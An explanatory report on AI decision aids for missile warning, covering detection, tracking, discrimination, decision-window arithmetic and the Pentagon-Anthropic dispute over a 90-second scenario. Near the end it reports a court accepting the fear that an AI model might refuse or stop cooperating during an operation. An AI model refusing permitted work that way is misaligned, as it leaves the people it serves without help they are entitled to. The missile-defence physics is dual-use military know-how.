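# AI decision aids for missile warning when there are only minutes or seconds to respond

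## What missile warning involves and where software enters

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, judging what kind of missile it is and where it will land, and telling the people who have to act. Armed forces do this with infrared satellites, radars and a great deal of software. They have little time, because an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive and a short-range one only a few minutes. The warnings go to air-defence crews, who may fire at the incoming missiles, and to national leaders, who may decide to fire back if the attack looks nuclear. For both groups, military planners want software that ranks threats and suggests responses as well as plotting the missiles' paths, and they increasingly want machine learning to do part of that work.

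### From ignition to response

If a launcher fires a short-range ballistic missile at an air base 300 kilometres away, the first sign is the heat of the missile's engine. The United States watches for this heat with infrared satellites. CSIS's *A study on Situational Awareness and Strategic Stability* records that four dedicated satellites of the current type, the Space-Based Infrared System, were launched between 2011 and 2018 to replace an older generation. One satellite gives little more than a line of sight to the flame, but adding a second at a different angle fixes the flame's position in three dimensions, which US operators call stereo coverage.

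The next step is unusually well documented because the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that newer procedures and computers may have replaced some of what it describes, but argues that the basic design still holds. Satellite data go to a main control station in Colorado and also directly to Army ground stations closer to the fighting; the instruction lists detachments in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan. Software at these sites has to distinguish launches from aurora, solar glare, interference and satellites already in orbit, all of which can look like a launch. An operator then releases a warning message. In peacetime this takes two separate actions, such as pressing the release button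 twice, to prevent accidental warnings, but the site commander may reduce it to one in a crisis.

The message gives an estimated time to impact and the area at risk. The operator also opens a voice conference and reports whether there was one launch or several, and from which country. By then the missile may have climbed into view of a radar, which sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. Ground radars do most of this tracking, and aircraft with radars can fill gaps in coverage. Software joins successive readings into a track, the computed path of one object.

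Once the engine stops, a satellite that looks for engine heat loses the missile, but the missile is now in free fall and physics does the forecasting. Leaving out the air and the curve of the Earth, the distance it covers is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is its speed at engine cut-off, θ the angle of its climb and g the acceleration of gravity. At 1.7 kilometres per second and 45 degrees this comes to about 295 kilometres. Because speed enters squared, a one per cent error in the measured speed moves the predicted impact by about two per cent, or six kilometres, which is enough to send the wrong town to its shelters. Real software adds drag, the height at cut-off and the Earth's rotation, and corrects the answer with every new radar reading.

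Spent boosters and debris fly along with some warheads, and many missiles also carry balloons, decoys, jammers and clouds of reflective strips known as chaff, which the Defense Intelligence Ballistic Missile Analysis Committee (2020), a US intelligence body, calls penetration aids. Telling the warhead from everything else is called discrimination. (The Strategic Command instruction uses the same word for a coarser distinction, between launches that threaten US interests and launches that do not.) Some radars, such as the American AN/TPY-2, have one mode for spotting missiles as they rise and another for guiding interceptors, the missiles fired to destroy incoming ones, towards a descending warhead (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*).

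If the missile might be heading for North America, more people and more checks are involved. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) lists four steps: surveillance, correlation of the sensor data with intelligence, warning, and assessment. In these cases the United States wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar, to report the same event. This practice, called dual phenomenology, helps catch false alarms because sunlight that fools an infrared sensor will not produce a radar echo. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air and space defence command, then judges whether the warning is valid. That assessment goes to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference call.

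### The missiles

The free-fall forecast works much better for some missiles than for others. A ballistic missile burns its engine early and coasts the rest of the way. Short-range ballistic missiles fly 300 to 1,000 kilometres under the US intelligence classes used by Dunham (2020), although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ballistic vs. Cruise Missiles Fact Sheet* (2017) counts everything under 1,000 kilometres as short-range. Medium-range ballistic missiles fly 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land, travels more than 5,500 kilometres and typically carries one or more nuclear warheads, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's chart *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025). A submarine-launched ballistic missile can have any range, and the submarine can shorten the flight by moving closer before it fires. A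 cruise missile stays inside the atmosphere and can manoeuvre extensively. A hypersonic glide vehicle usually rides up on a ballistic missile, then glides at more than five times the speed of sound, 15 to 50 kilometres above the ground, for at least half of its flight.

Cruise missiles and glide vehicles are especially hard to warn of. A cruise missile's small engine gives off little heat for satellites to detect, and its low flight path keeps it below the horizon of distant radars. Satellites can detect a glide vehicle's booster, but the vehicle can turn after separating from it, so the impact area that software computed when the booster cut off can be wrong a few minutes later.

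### Two decisions and what a mistake costs

An air-defence crew decides whether to fire interceptors and which interceptor, if any, should go to which incoming object, a choice planners call weapon assignment. The crew can fail to stop a real threat or fire on friendly aircraft, and both happened in Kuwait within about a day in March 2026, during the US operation against Iran. On 1 March an Iranian jet-powered drone got past the defences at Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers, according to the US Army investigation described in Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). Although this was a drone and not a missile, it shows the harm a threat can do when it gets through, even where, as Arab News' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reported, the Army had made "every effort" to prevent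 the deaths. Late that evening, Washington time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a release from CENTCOM, the US command for the region. Neither incident was a test of a decision aid, but together they show why a crew cannot protect itself by always firing or always holding back.

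A national leader who receives a missile warning must decide whether to retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the President can authorise their use. If the leader retaliates against a false alarm, that retaliation is itself the first strike, but if the leader dismisses a real attack, missiles in silos and the command posts that control them may be destroyed before any order goes out. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, published by bidt, a German institute for research on digital transformation, says that errors in ordinary weapon systems usually have limited effects, while an error in missile warning could put the survival of humanity at stake.

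False alarms have reached this level before. On 3 October 1979 a US radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook a space object for a submarine-launched missile, and the military convened a Threat Assessment Conference, as the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* recounts. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The report passed the prescribed checks, and regulations required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to pass it on. He judged it a false alarm because he thought an American attack with only five missiles unlikely. The bidt article cites this as evidence for the importance of human empathy. Petrov's feelings may well have played a part, but the reasoning the article reports rests on his idea of what a real first strike would look like.

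US procedures reflect these different stakes. For missiles aimed at forces in a region, US commanders have adopted what the 2011 instruction calls "assured" warning, in which they accept more false reports in exchange for speed. A soldier who runs to a shelter unnecessarily loses a few minutes. For strategic warning, the kind that could lead to a nuclear response, the instruction allows "little room for error". Both kinds use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, so a fault in that equipment can affect warnings to both the crew and the President, as Hayes points out.

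### What a decision aid is

A decision aid is software that sorts data, assesses a threat or recommends an action while a person keeps the decision. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has switched it on. The nuclear warning software that Saltini and colleagues describe is a decision aid. It computes each missile's trajectory, impact point and time to target, compares the tracks with intelligence databases to judge whether an alert is genuine, and presents options. It does not decide whether to launch, but it can carry out a launch decision at machine speed after a person has authorised it.

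In *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) define a military AI decision support system by six functions: it ingests data, generates insights for a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its knowledge with other authorised users, and interfaces directly with existing systems. As an example of generating insights, they describe software that shows a tactical air defender which airborne objects might pose a threat and which friendly units are available to intercept them.

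The other five functions also fit this post fairly easily. Ingesting would mean combining satellite messages, radar tracks and the positions of friendly aircraft, and a failure there could make a friendly F-15 appear on the screen as a threat. Enabling would let the crew choose what the screen shows during a raid. Automating would send the engagement order to a launcher once the crew had approved it. Sharing would pass the picture to a neighbouring battery or an ally, after removing anything the recipient isn't allowed to see. Interfacing would save an operator from retyping coordinates while a missile is on its way. Most of these are routine tasks, and an aid that did only those could still be useful.

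The word "AI" covers three different kinds of software here. The first is fixed-rule software, which follows conditions that engineers wrote in advance. A rule might classify an object as a ballistic missile if it is above a certain speed and descending at a certain angle towards a defended site. Patriot, a ground-based American air-defence system, and Aegis, its counterpart on warships, have had rule-based "expert systems" since the 1980s. An engineer can trace a wrong answer back to a rule, but the rules cover only the situations the engineers thought of.

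Developers train a pattern-recognition model by showing it many recordings labelled as warhead, decoy, aircraft or glare. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The model can learn differences that nobody knew how to write as a rule. CSET, in a separate report on military decision support, warns that such systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data about combat are scarce. A model may therefore misidentify a new type of enemy decoy.

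Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on vast amounts of text and generate text. In a command post they could summarise reports or answer an officer's questions in plain words. Their output can also sound confident when it is wrong and include made-up justifications, which is a drawback in missile warning.

CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, for which good models and directly observed data are lacking. Missile warning involves both. Ordinary software has used physics for decades to predict where a ballistic missile will land, but judging whether five missiles are the start of a war requires predicting what people will do. An air-defence crew can do much of its job with the first kind of prediction. A national leader needs both, and trained models have very little data from which to learn the second,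 since there has never been a nuclear missile attack.

In military usage, a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action. For example, the Maven Smart System, a US targeting system, transfers fire orders to artillery units only after a person approves. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts while a person supervises and can stop it, as when operators activate the automatic engagement that Patriot and Aegis offer. A crew can therefore turn the same equipment from an aid into something close to an autonomous weapon by changing its mode. The stated American position is that a human stays in the loop for nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be "central" to modernising nuclear command systems and that human judgement would remain the final authority. Approval may still involve little judgement. The bidt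 article expresses doubt that staff could check the machine in the time available, and CSET lists automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should make them question it, among the risks.

The strongest claims for military decision aids concern slower work than missile warning. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that take hours or even days into ones that take seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite him in a paper about planning air strikes and resupplying artillery. Missile warning allows only minutes or seconds, so whether an aid helps depends first on how much time remains for human judgement after detection, assessment, relay and the response itself. It then depends on what the software adds in that time, which might be speed, accuracy or only a clearer screen. It also depends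 on whose data the software needs. In both of their planning cases, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that getting the data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software, even though one country's armed forces held all of it. Many states that face missile attack own no warning satellites and rely on an ally to pass them launch data, an arrangement known as shared early warning.

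## How much time there is to decide

News reports usually quote a missile's flight time, but nobody gets to spend all of it deciding. Part of the flight is over before a sensor registers the launch, and the response needs time to work once someone has ordered it. What remains is the decision window:

decision window = flight time − detection time − assessment time − relay time − execution time

Detection time runs from a missile's ignition until a sensor first registers it. Assessment time is how long software and analysts take to identify the missile and work out where it is going, and relay time is how long their answer takes to reach the person who decides. Execution time comes after the decision. For an air-defence battery, it is mostly the interceptor's flight to the intercept point, and for a nuclear force, it is the time needed to transmit the order and launch the missiles from their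 silos.

The formula also separates three quantities that are often confused. Flight time runs from launch to impact. Warning time runs from the first sensor detection to impact, so it equals flight time minus detection time. Decision time is the time available to decide, and it is always the shortest of the three.

The subtraction slightly underestimates the time to decide because it counts the steps as if they happened one after another. A battery can ready its launchers while analysts are still debating the track. The result can also be negative, in which case only decisions people made before the launch can affect the response.

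### A missile from Russia

An intercontinental missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Published estimates of how much of that time the President would have to decide vary widely, and the formula helps explain why. The inputs in this table are illustrative round numbers, not official figures.

| Minutes | Officials act on satellite data alone | Officials wait for radar as well |
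|---|---|---|
| Flight | 30 | 30 |
| Detection | 1 | 10 |
| Assessment | 2 | 4 |
| Relay | 3 | 5 |
| Execution | 4 | 8 |
| Left for the President | 20 | 3 |

*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025), a short article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives one of the longer estimates. It says the United States has "potentially less than 20 minutes" to decide whether to retaliate once it detects a launch. Higgins assumes that the President wants to launch under attack, meaning to fire American missiles before the incoming ones land. He does not break the figure down, but it fits the left-hand column, where every step goes quickly.

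Estimates of two or three minutes depend on assumptions close to those in the right-hand column. More than half of the difference between the columns comes from the wait for warheads to climb into a radar's view. Dual phenomenology requires this wait, so the check that protects a president from a false alarm also uses the most time. Slower execution accounts for another four minutes of the difference. Outsiders have to guess at several of these inputs, which is probably the main reason the published figures differ so much.

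Ronald Reagan gave a third figure in his memoir *An American Life* (1990). He wrote that Soviet submarines off the East Coast could destroy the White House within six or eight minutes, and complained of having six minutes to decide how to respond. But six minutes was the missiles' flight time. Even in the quick column, the deductions total ten minutes, which is longer than the flight, so a president in Washington could not count on deciding before the warheads arrived.

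All of these estimates assume a president who wants to fire before impact. A president willing to absorb the attack and retaliate later, for example from submarines, does not face the same deadline.

### Shorter flights

For shorter ranges the free-fall equation from the previous section also gives the flight time. A missile that leaves at speed v and angle θ stays up for 2v sin(θ)/g, and replacing the speed with the range R gives

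T = √(2R tan(θ) / g)

A missile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least speed, takes about 200 seconds to fly the 195 kilometres or so from Pyongyang to Seoul. From 50 kilometres away, it takes about 100 seconds. The same calculation gives 8.5 minutes for the 1,290 kilometres from Pyongyang to Tokyo and 9.5 minutes for the 1,600 kilometres or so from central Iran to Tel Aviv. At those longer ranges, the curve of the Earth adds a little under a minute, and the time the missile takes to reach full speed adds roughly half a minute more. The totals are about 10 minutes to Tokyo and about 11 to Tel Aviv.

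An attacker can shorten these times by firing at a lower angle. At 25 degrees instead of 45, the flight takes about a third less time and the missile needs only about 14 per cent more speed. A missile from Pyongyang would then reach Seoul in about 136 seconds. These figures ignore air resistance, which makes low paths harder than the equation suggests. Reagan's six to eight minutes also fits the formula if the submarine is roughly 640 to 1,130 kilometres from its target.

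None of these figures is a decision time, because other steps take up part of the missile's flight. For Seoul, they could take up nearly all of it. If detection took 30 seconds, assessment 20, relay 20 and the interceptor's flight 60, a 200-second missile flight would leave 70 seconds to decide and a 136-second flight would leave six.

### Two minutes at Al Udeid

On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, a Qatari air base that hosts American forces. Three days later, in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that two Patriot batteries with about 44 soldiers had stayed behind to protect the base (Caine, 2025). According to Caine, a lieutenant of 25 or 26 was responsible for the defence, sitting in a vehicle beside an early warning operator. They knew they would have "approximately two minutes,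 120 seconds, to either succeed or fail".

Caine did not say when the 120 seconds started or what they included. By the formula above, a missile fired from 300 kilometres away flies for about four minutes, and one from deeper inside Iran flies for longer. His figure therefore looks more like the time between the battery getting a usable warning and the last moment when firing would do any good than the full flight time. It has to cover the interceptors' flight as well as the crew's thinking, so the crew would have less than 120 seconds to decide. Caine himself said that the defenders had "only seconds to make complex decisions".

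The crew also had to divide those seconds among all the incoming missiles. If ten arrived together and the lieutenant considered them one at a time, he or she would have 12 seconds for each. This is one reason batteries use software to rank threats even when a person approves every shot.

The soldiers coped partly because they and their commanders had made many of the decisions earlier in the day. Signs of an Iranian attack had reached US forces that morning. Commanders moved most people off the base, and towards sunset they ordered the batteries to point their launchers north. A crew of five outside the vehicles then turned a key that handed control of the missiles to the lieutenant. When Iran fired at about 7:30 in the evening, nobody had to work out who was attacking or from which direction, and there was much less on the base to lose. In a surprise attack, the soldiers and their commanders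 would have had to make all of those decisions in the same two minutes.

The defence went well, though public accounts differ slightly on how well. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reported that American and Qatari Patriots had defeated the attack with no casualties among either country's forces. Caine acknowledged reports that something had got through. He said it was probably the largest single Patriot engagement in US military history, but he kept the number of interceptors secret and did not describe what the batteries' software recommended or whether it fired automatically. The episode shows that a prepared crew can work within about two minutes, but not how much the software contributed.

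### What a radar can reach

Against targets that fly low, the curve of the Earth limits warning time more than the quality of the radar does. Radar pulses travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot pick up a missile that is still below the horizon. The distance at which the missile comes into view is approximately

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the target, both in metres. Plain geometry on a round Earth would give 3.57 instead of 4.12. The larger number allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly downwards and lets them reach a little past the visible horizon.

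A radar 10 metres above the sea would first detect a cruise missile flying at 20 metres when it was about 31 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile would arrive about 105 seconds later. At 1,000 metres per second, it would arrive in 31 seconds.

The share of the 105 seconds that the crew can spend deciding depends on how far from the ship they want to hit the missile. If the radar needs 10 seconds to build a reliable track and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, they have about 50 seconds to decide if they are content to hit the missile 10 kilometres away. A more cautious captain, who wants to hit it at 20 kilometres to leave time for another try, has about six seconds.

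A glide vehicle flies much higher, so it comes into view much farther away. At an altitude of 50 kilometres, the same radar could detect it about 930 kilometres away, if the radar has enough power. But at 5 kilometres per second, the vehicle covers that distance in about 190 seconds. At 15 kilometres, the bottom of the usual gliding band, it would appear about 520 kilometres away and leave a little over 100 seconds. Real glide vehicles slow down as they descend, which adds some time.

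The table compares these cases. Figures whose basis is listed as a calculation come from the formulas above, not from measured attacks.

| Case | Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia to the United States, land-based missile | about 30 min | Flight time | Standard estimate |
| The same attack, seen from the White House | under 20 min | Decision time | Higgins |
| Submarine off the US East Coast | 6 to 8 min | Flight time | Reagan's memoir |
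| Pyongyang to Seoul | 2¼ to 3⅓ min | Flight time | Calculation |
| Pyongyang to Tokyo | about 10 min | Flight time | Calculation |
| Central Iran to Tel Aviv | about 11 min | Flight time | Calculation |
| Ship attacked by a sea-skimming missile | about 105 s | Warning time, own radar only | Calculation |
| Glide vehicle at 50 km altitude | about 190 s | Warning time, own radar only | Calculation |
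| Patriot crew at Al Udeid, 2025 | about 120 s | Time to decide and fire (probable reading) | Caine |

### What a satellite adds

A satellite looks down from above, so it doesn't have the ship's horizon problem. Take a glide vehicle that flies for 700 seconds in all: 100 seconds of climb and then 3,000 kilometres of gliding at 5 kilometres per second. With only its own radar, a battery first picks the vehicle up after about 513 seconds. If assessment takes 20 seconds, relay 10 and the interceptor's flight 60, the decision window is

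700 − 513 − 20 − 10 − 60 = 97 seconds

Now suppose that a satellite detects the launch after 60 seconds and that the message needs another 60 to reach the crew. With assessment and execution unchanged, the window becomes

700 − 60 − 20 − 60 − 60 = 500 seconds

Warning time also grows, from 187 seconds to 640. The extra 400 seconds in the window are less useful than the last 97, because the satellite can report that something has been launched and roughly in which direction, but the vehicle can turn once its engine has stopped, and most batteries need a radar track before they can aim. In those 400 seconds the crew can point the radar, get people into shelters, check where friendly aircraft are and agree on what they will fire at, but they usually can't choose an aim point. If the crew can launch the interceptor using data from another radar further forward, they can use more of the time for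 firing.

Satellites help much less against the sea-skimming missile because its engine is small and cool. Raising the radar helps more. From an aircraft at 9,000 metres, the radar horizon for the same missile is about 410 kilometres away, which increases the warning from 105 seconds to nearly 23 minutes.

In each case, the extra time depends on receiving data from someone else's sensor. A state without warning satellites, such as Ukraine, has those 400 seconds only if an ally sends the data promptly.

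### The 90-second hypothetical

The shortest decision window in recent public debate came from a contract dispute. In autumn 2025 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked the AI company Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its language model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, attacked the first restriction by asking whether Anthropic would let its software help stop a hypothetical missile strike.

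There are several versions of the story. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported it first, on 24 February. In his version, the exchange took place in early December and concerned hypersonic missiles heading for American soil. People familiar with the administration told him that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a reprint from the Washington Post, the exchange took place at a meeting in January and concerned a single intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official in that article summarised Amodei's answer as an offer to take a call and work it out.

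Neither report mentions 90 seconds. The number comes from Michael, who told Pirate Wires (2026), an online magazine, that he had described to Anthropic a barrage at hypersonic speeds with "90 seconds to act". By his account, Anthropic replied that this might be an exception but "just call me every time". He said 20 people in the room could confirm it.

Anthropic called the account of its reply "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language it had proposed would have let its models support missile defence. Michael has since partly agreed. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him recalling the company's answer to the missile example as "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." Both sides now say an exception was on offer, but they still disagree about whether it would have required a phone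 call. Every account of the conversation comes from people with a stake in the dispute. The dates do little to settle it either, since the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Michael and Amodei were exchanging emails from 4 December until early March.

The court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the department used the model, so no crew would have had to call the company to unlock its software. A second court gave weight to a separate concern that the model itself might refuse an instruction.

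That second case is still open. After the talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The California court struck down one designation on 27 August 2026 as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and accepted as reasonable the fear that a model might stop cooperating during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that the law required malicious intent. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds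 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably agree to it.

Michael's broader argument was against having exceptions, because nobody can list in advance every use that a department of three million people will need over the next 20 years. That would be true even if the missile took an hour. But the 90 seconds made the phone call sound absurd, and officials use figures like it to argue that a human has no time to take part, so the figure is worth checking against the formula.

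### When 90 seconds is the right number

Michael's figure of 90 seconds is far too short for an intercontinental attack on the United States. A missile from China would fly for about half an hour, and a glide vehicle covering 10,000 kilometres at 5 kilometres per second would need 33 minutes. American satellites would normally detect the launch. Even if detection, assessment, relay and the interceptor's flight took a generous 15 minutes in total, about 15 minutes would remain to decide, ten times Michael's figure. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast would leave much less time, but neither the intercontinental version of the story nor the Chinese one mentions a submarine.

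A ship or a forward base that has only its own radar has roughly 90 seconds to decide. In the calculation above, the glide vehicle at 50 kilometres altitude left a window of 97 seconds. A sea-skimming missile at 350 metres per second would reach the ship 90 seconds after it appeared, so the crew would have less than that to decide. A satellite cue makes the glide vehicle much easier to deal with but does little to help against the sea-skimming missile.

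People can work under that kind of time pressure. By Caine's account, the Patriot crew at Al Udeid had 120 seconds, not much more than 90, and a lieutenant was in charge. Michael told All-In (2026), a business podcast, that a human lacks the reaction time and may not be able to tell the payload from the decoys "with their own eyes". The second point is true but doesn't rule out a human decision, since air-defence crews already read tracks off a screen. Software can pick out the payload while a person still decides whether to fire.

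Judging by the same interview, Michael's 90 seconds are probably the time left to hit a missile while it is still climbing in one piece with its engine burning. He told All-In that when a Chinese hypersonic missile comes up, "you've got 90 seconds before it separates" and releases its decoys, and that the United States wants to hit it from space. He was describing Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, which would put some of its interceptors in orbit. The figure is reasonable because large missiles typically burn for three to five minutes and smaller boosters for less, and a satellite needs some of that time to detect the flame and establish a track.

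But the interceptor needs most of those 90 seconds to reach the rocket. If it averages 5 kilometres per second, it can reach a rocket 450 kilometres away in 90 seconds. If an operator spends 30 of those seconds deciding, the reach falls to 300 kilometres. The area that one interceptor covers is proportional to the square of its reach, so the United States would need about 2.25 times as many interceptors in orbit to cover the same launch sites. The geometry supports Michael's case for automation much more clearly for this design than for a Patriot battery, because even a few seconds of human thought would increase the number of interceptors needed.

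Michael also called the shot low-risk because it happens in space and the target is "trying to hit you". That is harder to accept, because a missile's impact point depends on its speed and direction when the engine stops, and no software can determine it earlier. A rocket that is still burning might be on a test flight or carrying a satellite, and an interceptor might destroy it above the country that launched it. That country could see the destruction of a harmless rocket as the start of a war.

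Somebody therefore has to judge whether an attack is likely before the machine may fire, and a person could not do that well in what was left of 90 seconds. At Al Udeid, commanders made that judgement in the morning, hours before the first launch. A president or a commander could switch orbital interceptors to automatic fire when a crisis began and switch them off when it passed. They would then have hours or days to decide, but would not know which rocket the system would eventually shoot at.

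## How software turns sensor data into a warning

Whether a crew has six seconds or 70 to decide, it works from symbols on a screen, and software has already made several judgements to produce them. The software has picked out a bright spot, ruled out glare, joined successive readings into a track, merged that track with those from other sensors, classified the object, predicted where it will land and, in newer systems, estimated how likely its judgement is to be right. Engineers have had fixed formulas for much of this work for decades. Machine learning helps most with telling one thing from another and least where physics already gives the answer.

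### Finding the flame

An infrared satellite takes digital images of the Earth, and software checks them for unusually bright spots. The software estimates each pixel's normal brightness, subtracts that from the reading and flags the pixel if the difference exceeds a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold as a multiple of σ (sigma), the typical size of the sensor's random noise.

A lower threshold finds fainter missiles but raises more false alarms. Suppose a sensor has 4 million pixels, takes one picture a second and has noise that follows a bell curve. With a threshold of 5 standard deviations (5σ), noise alone pushes about one pixel per picture over the threshold, or roughly 100,000 a day. Software can remove nearly all of these by waiting for a bright spot to appear in three pictures in a row, each time within a patch of 100 pixels around its last position. Noise then produces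 a false track about once in 33 years. Lowering the threshold to 4σ lets the sensor find flames that are a fifth dimmer, but under the same rule noise produces about 110 false tracks a day.

Sunlit clouds and ground fires cause more trouble than sensor noise because they really are bright and can last for many pictures. The Defense Support Program satellites, which the US Space Force retired in September 2026 after more than 50 years of missile warning, also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Software with fixed rules removes such clutter by keeping a map of known hot places, comparing each picture with the one before and calculating where the sun will reflect.

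That works best from a high orbit, where a satellite stays over the same part of the Earth. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency (SDA) is putting new warning satellites into low orbits, which bring the sensors closer to the missiles but give each satellite only about ten minutes over an area. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says the satellites' speed over the ground makes it harder to separate a target from the background. A trained model might help because it can learn how glare spreads across a cloud or how a fire flickers. If it rejected clutter reliably, engineers could lower the detection threshold and find dimmer missiles sooner.

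### From bright spots to tracks

Software then joins each bright spot to later readings. A standard method is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. It predicts where the object should be next and corrects the prediction when a new reading arrives:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

The filter moves its estimate from the predicted position toward the radar reading by a fraction K = P / (P + R) of the gap between them. P is the square of the prediction's typical error, and R is the square of the reading's. If the prediction is typically off by 2 kilometres and the radar by 1, then K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. When the radar places the missile 5 kilometres ahead of the prediction, the filter moves its estimate forward by 4 kilometres. The new estimate has a typical error of about 0.9 kilometres, smaller than that of either source alone.

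A trained model can add little to this for a missile in free fall. It is more likely to help match each reading to the right object. If a warhead and a spent booster fly 500 metres apart and the radar is typically off by a kilometre, the software can attach one object's readings to the other's track, and the battery may fire at the booster. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for new software, saying that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", according to DIU text quoted by Military Times.

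Software also has to merge tracks from several satellites to get stereo coverage. In the system GAO describes, a processor on each SDA satellite works out the missile's position in the image, its motion and its brightness, and sends these to the ground directly or through other satellites. Ground software sends the two-dimensional track straight to military and intelligence users, and also combines tracks from different satellites into a three-dimensional one.

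The sensors also have to agree about time and direction, because small errors in either can make the software mistake one missile for two. A clock error of a tenth of a second misplaces a missile flying at 5 kilometres per second by 500 metres. A pointing error of 10 microradians, less than a thousandth of a degree, misplaces it by 10 metres if the sensor is 1,000 kilometres away, but by 360 metres if the sensor is in the high orbit that older warning satellites use, about 36,000 kilometres up.

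Software can also count the same evidence twice. If one satellite's report reaches a command post by two routes and the software treats the copies as separate observations, the merged track looks more certain than it is. Recording where each report came from gets harder as the number of sources grows. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a NORAD program called Pathfinder that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which were previously kept in separate systems. NORAD says operators can now assess threats faster, which is plausible, but Mishra and Reiner give no measured times.

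### Warhead, decoy or something else

Missile early-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result, according to Mishra and Reiner. They write that nuclear planners have preferred "deterministic" systems, which always give the same output for the same input. A neural network with frozen settings can do that too, but engineers can't trace its errors as they can with a rule.

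Rules work well for the coarse question of what kind of missile has taken off, because burn time, brightness and speed differ a good deal between types. Discrimination between a warhead and its decoys is harder. In space, a balloon and a warhead that leave the rocket at the same speed follow the same path. They separate only when they reach the air, where an object slows down at a rate of

a = ρv² / (2β)

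Here ρ is the air density, v is the object's speed, and β is its mass divided by the product of its frontal area and drag coefficient. At an altitude of 90 kilometres and a speed of 7 kilometres per second, a warhead with a β of 5,000 kilograms per square metre slows by less than 0.02 metres per second each second, while a balloon with a β of 5 slows by about 17. A radar can tell them apart within seconds, but by then an intercontinental warhead is well under a minute from the ground.

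Defenders who want to fire earlier have to use subtler signs, such as how an object wobbles or how quickly it cools. Developers hope that trained models can detect these signs, but the sensors have to record them first. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked for sensors that could tell decoys from real threats, and planned to demonstrate them in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. An enemy can put the warhead inside a balloon like the empty ones used as decoys, which would remove many of the signs that a model had learned.

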